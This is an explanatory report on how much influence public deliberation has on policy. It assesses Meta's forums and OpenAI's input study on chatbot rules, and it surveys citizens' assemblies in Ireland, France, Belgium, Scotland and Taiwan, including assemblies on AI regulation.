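The "democracy levels" framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues published in 2024, grades how much authority an organisation gives to a democratic process. It runs from level 0, where the organisation decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system holds full authority over the matter. At level 1 a democratic process informs the decision, but the organisation still makes it. At higher levels the organisation hands over more of the decision-making, including the choice of options, the final decision and eventually the choice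 of which questions to take up.

Meta's forums and OpenAI's study both belong at level 1, although OpenAI's study went deeper into the wording of the rules. OpenAI's researchers and models wrote the options, and its staff chose among them. Participants would have had somewhat more authority if they had drafted the alternative rules and OpenAI had promised to pick one. They would have had much more if OpenAI had promised in advance to adopt whichever rule they preferred, within published safety limits.

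Giving participants little influence is sometimes reasonable. Few people would want 1,000 survey participants to have the final say on whether a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, and early experiments are poorly suited to binding votes. But OpenAI and Meta could safely hand over some decisions now, such as how a chatbot should tell users that it remembers them. Neither company has announced which decisions it would hand over, or when, so people can't tell whether these exercises are leading to more public influence.

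### The five questions about OpenAI and Meta

Participants in Meta's forums were chosen through samples meant to resemble each country's population, and they had time to learn about the subject. OpenAI's study reached more countries but left out people who could not read English. OpenAI also asked participants to judge answers from the user's perspective, so nobody represented the voters who would receive a tailored political message.

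OpenAI was open to clarifying its rules but much less open to changing the firmest limits. Meta did not publish its plans before the forums, so it is unclear whether it had already made its decisions about memory and human-like chatbots.

OpenAI's users got clearer permission to write political content for a general audience and probably to criticise pseudoscientific practices. People who wanted tailored persuasion or erotica did not get it, which protected some people who might otherwise have been targeted. No particular group is known to have gained or lost from Meta's forums.

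OpenAI gave reasons for the main proposals it turned down and released its data, so outsiders can look for popular requests that never became proposals. Stanford published what Meta's participants thought, but Meta has not responded to their conclusions point by point.

If either company ignored the input, people could only complain or use a different product. The companies could change this without a law by promising to publish a reasoned reply to each recommendation within a fixed time, as some citizens' assemblies can already expect from public authorities.

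## Citizens' assemblies: what happens to their recommendations

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments usually adopt some of what an assembly recommends, often in a weaker form, and most are free to ignore the rest. German-speaking Belgium is unusual because a 2019 law requires its parliament to debate the recommendations and justify any it rejects. Several assemblies have discussed AI, but no AI rule is known to exist only because an assembly recommended it.

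### From the lottery to the vote

Ireland set up six assemblies between 2012 and 2023. According to the Citizens' Assembly website, organisers write to randomly chosen households, and each household can put forward one adult. Nobody can volunteer without such a letter, and politicians and registered lobbyists generally can't take part. Applicants give details such as age, gender and occupation. The organisers then hold a second lottery with a quota for each group, a method called stratified random selection.

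Organisers need the quotas because some people are more likely than others to accept an invitation. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places and 600 of them have degrees, although only 40 percent of adults do. An ordinary lottery would pick about 60 graduates. With quotas, the organisers draw 40 names from the 600 graduates and 60 from the other 400 applicants. A graduate then has about a 7 percent chance of a place, and anyone else has a 15 percent chance.

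Members meet over several weekends. They hear from experts and people who work in the field, read submissions from the public, and discuss the evidence at small tables with a trained facilitator. At the end they vote on recommendations. Participants in deliberative polls, such as those Meta held, have similar discussions but finish by filling in a survey.

### Whom the members resemble, and whether they change their minds

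Assemblies look much more like the population than parliaments do. In France, people without higher education make up 70 percent of the voting-age population but only 9 percent of the deputies elected in 2017, according to La Vie des idées' *Deciding Together*. They made up 66 percent of the Citizens' Convention for Climate, an assembly of 150 people that met in 2019 and 2020.

Quotas for age and education don't guarantee a representative range of opinions, though. Courant (2021) points out in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* that the French organisers did not check what members already thought about climate change, whereas the organisers of a British climate assembly did. People who give up seven long weekends to discuss the climate probably worry about it more than most people do. An assembly on AI would have the same problem unless its organisers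 recruited people with no interest in AI, whom Anthropic's experiment screened out.

CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a review from a British research centre, finds that national climate assemblies can increase members' knowledge and encourage them to live more sustainably. Members' opinions may change less. In Taiwan's 2024 deliberation on AI, support for three of the main proposals shifted by less than five percentage points. When opinions hardly change, the government could have learned nearly as much about what people want from an ordinary survey, but a survey would not have shown that they still wanted it after hearing the objections.

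### Ireland: assemblies followed by referendums

Irish governments can change the constitution only by referendum, so some assembly recommendations have gone to a public vote. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 and the legalisation of abortion in 2018, both after an assembly had recommended the change. On abortion, 64 percent of the assembly favoured access without restriction, and 66 percent of voters then approved the constitutional amendment. *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* (Glennon, 2024) calls this a "striking correlation". The closeness of the two figures was partly luck, since a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points.

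Glennon argues that the assembly mattered because it gave politicians a worked-out plan when the public already wanted change. Members had proposed a detailed framework for the new law, and a parliamentary committee broadly endorsed it. The government promised to legislate along those lines if the referendum passed, so voters knew what law to expect.

The record on less famous recommendations is mixed. David Farrell, who was research director of the first assembly, the Convention on the Constitution, published a table of its outcomes on politicalreform.ie in July 2018. The government had rejected the convention's proposals on one of its ten topics, economic and social rights, and had made no visible progress on another, women's participation in politics. Farrell counted at least some progress on the other eight, but his definition was generous. It included promised referendums that had not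 yet taken place, and a proposal to change the minimum age for presidential candidates that voters had rejected in a referendum.

Farrell's table also shows that an authority can follow advice without giving reasons. The government never formally responded to the convention's 12 recommendations on reforming the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, but the Dáil adopted most of them in 2016 by changing its own rules.

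A commenter on Farrell's post doubted that the assemblies had mattered at all, arguing that junior coalition partners wanted the referendums anyway and that an assembly spared the larger party a fight with its conservative wing. This is hard to rule out, but the detailed abortion proposal did more than provide political cover, because it gave the committee something specific to work from.

#### The wording that the government changed

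In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that had also followed an assembly. One would have extended the constitution's protection of the family to "durable relationships" outside marriage. The other would have replaced a clause about women's role in the home with one about care. According to *"No" in referendums on gender equality*, 67.7 percent voted against the first and 73.9 percent against the second.

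The assembly wanted to require the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. A parliamentary committee recommended similar wording. The government instead proposed that the state should only "strive to support" care, and only within families. Farrell (2024), in *The debate*, blames the defeats partly on the government's "arrogant dismissal" of the assembly's wording.

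Some voters may have wanted a stronger duty, but others opposed any change or didn't know what "durable relationships" meant. Glennon doubts that anyone can trace the result to a single cause. She notes that this assembly had made 45 recommendations on subjects ranging from domestic violence to women in politics, so it had far less time for each than the earlier assembly had for abortion. The Journal (2025) reported that the next government's programme committed to no constitutional change, which left future assemblies without an obvious route to a referendum.

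### France: 149 proposals and three counts

President Emmanuel Macron asked the French climate convention how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". He promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. Members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and ministers then negotiated the rest with members, lobbyists and other interested groups.

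Sources differ on how many recommendations survived. The table compares the government's figures, reported by Natura Sciences (2021), with Courant's and those in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025).

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in a changed form | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, February 2021 | 75 "implemented" and 71 "under way", with no separate figure for changes | | The 3 that Macron had rejected |
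| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | The remaining 29% |

The convention's proposals on advertising show how the same outcome can be classified in more than one way. Members wanted to ban advertising that people had not chosen to see, including billboards. According to a table published by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), the government moved away from that aim out of respect for free expression, free enterprise and property rights. It said it would require advertisers to switch off illuminated advertisements between 1 and 6 a.m. and would ban some outdoor panels. An official could record the billboard proposal as under way, but a member who had wanted billboards banned could just as fairly call it rejected.

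Courant also counted earlier, before parliament had passed the main climate law, while the later study could include four more years of policy. But over a longer period, more measures can pass for unrelated reasons, such as a rise in energy prices, so the 71 percent that the government had adopted in some form by 2025 does not measure influence. Averchenkova and colleagues offer better evidence of influence when they report that some of the proposals had not been part of the established political debate before the convention.

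They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and was more responsive to detailed proposals. The preference for incentives affects who pays, because taxpayers fund grants for insulating houses, while a ban on advertising polluting products would have cost manufacturers and advertisers money. The government left that ban out of its bill. Macron also abandoned a promised referendum on adding climate and biodiversity to the constitution.

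At their last meeting, members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals, but they gave 7.7 out of 10 to the idea that such conventions can improve democratic life.

### Which proposals survive

France's convention was one prominent case, whereas *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes that local authorities ran in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011. Most were participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend a set sum), advisory councils, planning exercises or workshops, rather than citizens' assemblies. The researchers used documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to each proposal by 2014.

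Authorities had fully implemented 35 percent of the proposals, partially implemented about half of the rest, and rejected the others. A statistical model estimated how each feature affected a proposal's chances of being implemented when the other features were held constant.

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and officials both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
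| The proposal challenges existing practice | 26% | 42% |
| It comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals did worse. Proposals did better when they had outside funding or came from processes with facilitators, good information and external experts. The town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no clear difference.

The 17 percent is the most relevant figure for judging influence. As Font and colleagues acknowledge, officials might well have carried out the ideas they already supported even without public participation. Participation is a likelier explanation when officials implemented an idea they did not fully support. Even this is uncertain, because the researchers asked about support years later, and a councillor who had doubts about a playground may remember always liking it if it turned out well.

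These were mostly small local proposals, such as a walking trail. A national AI law would be more like the costly, challenging proposals that did badly. In newer research on larger assemblies, CAST concludes that national climate assemblies seem to have had limited influence on policy so far, possibly because governments have no good procedure for incorporating the assemblies' recommendations.

### A duty to answer in German-speaking Belgium

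The German-speaking Community of Belgium has about 80,000 residents and makes its own laws on matters such as education and health. On 25 February 2019 its parliament passed a decree that set up a permanent Citizens' Council and gave it power to convene temporary assemblies. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes how the system works:

1. The council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have served in an earlier assembly. It invites residents to suggest topics and chooses among them.
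2. The council decides how large the assembly will be and when it must report. A parliamentary official recruits members by lottery from residents over 16 who hold no public office.
3. The assembly hears experts, deliberates with an outside moderator and agrees on recommendations.
4. Members discuss the recommendations with the relevant parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister must then say whether and how they will carry out each one, and justify any rejection.
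5. The council monitors what happens next. Parliament must hold two debates on the recommendations within a year of the assembly's report.

Parliament can still reject every recommendation, but the decree includes a duty to give reasons, which Kenya's Supreme Court declined to find in that country's constitution. The decree also gives a group of citizens who have been through the process themselves the task of checking on politicians. After most consultations, nobody outside the government has that job. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, from Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy, adds that the council receives regular reports on the government's progress.

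#### Results after six assemblies

The council had organised six assemblies by January 2025, on subjects including care, inclusive education and housing. The housing assembly made 45 recommendations, and the government carried out 20 of them, according to *45 ideas on the future of housing*, also published by Mehr Demokratie. Members presented their recommendations in March 2022 and received the committee's opinion in July. They discussed the government's implementation report with parliament only in October 2023, about 19 months after they had finished.

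Carnegie UK credits the assemblies with easier access to low-income housing, seats for residents' relatives on the boards of assisted-living facilities, and funding to attract young people into nursing. It also lists a ban on smartphones in schools. An assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total one, and a total ban took effect in 2025. Many European governments were restricting phones in schools during those years, so this government might have acted without the assemblies. The seats for relatives are better evidence of real influence, because a minister would be less likely to think of them without talking to families.

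Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), who have followed the system from the start, report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that politicians found many early recommendations too vague to turn into law, or already partly in force. Organisers responded by asking members to explain the purpose of each recommendation, so that lawmakers could pursue the aim even if they couldn't use the wording. The decree required only written updates, but Council members now also meet ministers informally and sit in on committee meetings, which makes it harder for ministers to be evasive than it would be in a letter.

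Parliament has also taken back some control. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* described politicians as having no say over topics, but an amendment to the decree now requires at least one topic to come from the parliament's leadership. Velghe and colleagues see an advantage in this because people can advise on laws that politicians are about to write, but they warn that the change needs monitoring. The same amendment reduced the number of assemblies from up to three a year to about one, because staff and council members could not keep up with the follow-up work.

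Scotland created a one-off legal duty for ministers to respond to its climate assembly within six months. They answered all 81 recommendations in December 2021, according to Scotland's Climate Assembly. The assembly's members then met again and published a reply to the government's response. That last step would be useful after any consultation, because the people who made a proposal are well placed to notice when a response doesn't address it.

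### Assemblies on AI

#### Taiwan: 447 people and an anti-fraud law

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held an online deliberation on how to use AI against false information and deepfakes. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 447 people discussed the options in small groups on the university's video platform. One question was whether to rely more on large platforms to regulate themselves. Participants completed a survey before and after the discussions, so the event was closer to a deliberative poll than to an assembly that writes its own recommendations.

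Most participants wanted platforms to do more. After the discussion, 89 percent thought large platforms should use technology to identify AI-generated content, up 2.6 points, according to Participedia, an online database of participation projects. According to the ministry's figures, quoted in a Japanese note on the results, 85.3 percent thought platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, and 85.5 percent wanted substantial fines for platforms that harmed it by misusing AI. Support for these two ideas fell by 3.2 and 4.4 points during the discussion.

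The cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reports that the package required platforms that sell advertising to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content, or face heavy fines and even suspension. The legislature passed it in July. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister during the deliberation, later said that the participants' ideas "became law", and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025.

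If this account is right, it is the best example of an assembly changing an AI-related law. But the cabinet made its decision less than seven weeks after the deliberation, and the government had been working on fraud for much longer. In May 2022, lawmakers from all parties were already urging regulators to act on internet fraud (Taipei Times, 2022). *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a study of Taiwan's responses to foreign information manipulation, dates a "fundamental shift" of official priorities towards fraud to 2022.

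After the event, the plans of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also concerned AI policy rather than the anti-scam law. The ministry said the results would inform AI policy, and announced a meeting with interested groups about how to evaluate AI systems. The fall in scams is evidence that the law worked, not that it came from the deliberation. The deliberation most likely helped by showing that the public would support penalties for powerful foreign platforms. Establishing that it did more would require comparing drafts of the package from before and after 23 March.

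#### Belgium, Switzerland and Ireland

In early 2024, while Belgium chaired meetings of EU ministers, its government asked a panel of 60 randomly selected residents how the EU should approach AI. EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to affect them. No EU rule is known to have changed because of the panel.

IPPOSI, an organisation of patient groups, researchers and companies, convened a jury of 24 people to discuss AI in Irish healthcare between September and December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that jurors called for strong legislation and a regulator. In November 2025 the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who agreed on 20 proposals about AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly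 on artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the proposals and a survey of 734 people, which gives some idea of how the wider public compares with the 40.

Neither of these has had a known effect on a rule. Their organisers were outside government, so no minister had promised to read or answer the results. Font and colleagues found that support from politicians and officials matters most, which suggests that assemblies organised outside government start at a disadvantage.

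*FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) reports that about 65 Brussels residents were due to discuss responsible digital technology for the regional government in autumn 2026. The subject covers the energy and raw materials that digital services use, as well as access to those services. The government is expecting the assembly's recommendations.

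Ireland has more experience with national citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, but has not announced one on AI. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a parliamentary committee asked for one in its first report on AI, among 85 recommendations. The committee repeated the request in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties.

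*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a cross-border assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both governments and AI companies. Independence would protect it from organisers who want a particular answer, but it would also mean that no authority had agreed in advance to act on its decisions. The Irish jury and the Swiss assembly already have this problem.

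### Objections and replies

Assemblies are expensive: the French convention cost €6.7 million, or about €45,000 per member. That is roughly 10 cents per person in France, a small price for advice on a major national law but far too much to spend on every regulation an AI regulator writes. Staff time can be a tighter limit than money, as German-speaking Belgium found. A government could reasonably save assemblies for a few questions of principle, such as whether police may use facial recognition, and use written comments for the details.

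Critics also say that a hundred people are too few to speak for millions. Even with a fair lottery, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has a 37 percent chance of having no member in an assembly of 99. Organisers can partly correct this by inviting people from small groups as witnesses. A process with more participants isn't necessarily more representative, since the thousands who answered Britain's copyright consultation were mostly from one side of the dispute. But members chosen by lottery have no mandate from voters, so Courant suggests putting an assembly's proposals to a referendum. A referendum would suit a constitutional change better than a technical standard, and few countries could hold one each time AI rules needed revising.

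Whoever organises an assembly can steer it. CAST notes that policymakers often set the format and focus, which affect the outcome. In France, Courant watched an official from the ecology ministry address all the members for 50 minutes, whereas a speaker from a think tank that favoured shrinking the economy got five minutes. Members also worked in five separate groups, so most of them voted on measures they had not examined. Members of an assembly on AI depend heavily on experts to explain the technology, so a list of speakers drawn mostly from AI companies could shape the result as much as the question the assembly is asked.

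Letting members choose some of the topics is a partial remedy. Parliament gave Ireland's convention eight topics, and the convention added two of its own, Dáil reform and economic and social rights. Politicians largely carried out the recommendations on Dáil reform but rejected those on economic and social rights, so members could raise an issue with the government but couldn't ensure that it accepted their recommendations.

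Governments can also cherry-pick, adopting some recommendations and rejecting others. A government is entitled to reject bad advice, and Font and colleagues accept that it may have sound reasons for doing so. But cherry-picking does harm when proposals depend on one another. Suppose an assembly accepts the use of AI in hiring on condition that employers have the software audited, list it in a public register and let rejected applicants ask for a human review. If the government adopts only the register, it can report that it adopted one recommendation in three, but members might have opposed the software without the other two safeguards. A duty to justify each rejection would not prevent cherry-picking, but it would force the government to explain why applicants don't need an audit.

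### The five questions about citizens' assemblies

The assembly members were closer to a cross-section of the public than the participants in any open consultation. People who ignore the invitation are still missing, and most assemblies don't check whether their opinions differ from those of the people who take part.

The assemblies differed greatly in how open the decision still was. Irish politicians were looking for a way forward on abortion. France's president had promised to forward the convention's proposals unfiltered, though parliament or voters could still have refused them. Taiwan's government was already committed to acting against fraud, and Belgium's AI panel met after the EU had made its main decisions.

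Irish women gained access to abortion after an assembly helped design the law. In France, measures that offered people incentives did better than those that restricted businesses. The only law linked to a deliberation on AI is Taiwan's, which protects people from fraudulent advertisements at the platforms' expense. It is uncertain how much the deliberation influenced that law.

Ireland's government and parliament promise to respond publicly to each assembly, but can be slow to do so. The law in Scotland and German-speaking Belgium required a response, and assembly members could reply to it.

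If a government ignores an assembly's recommendations, members can embarrass it publicly, as the French members did by marking its response out of ten. The Belgian council can keep asking ministers about a recommendation for years. The decree that set up the council remained in force after an election and a change of government, but parliament can amend it again, and nobody is known to have asked a court to enforce it.
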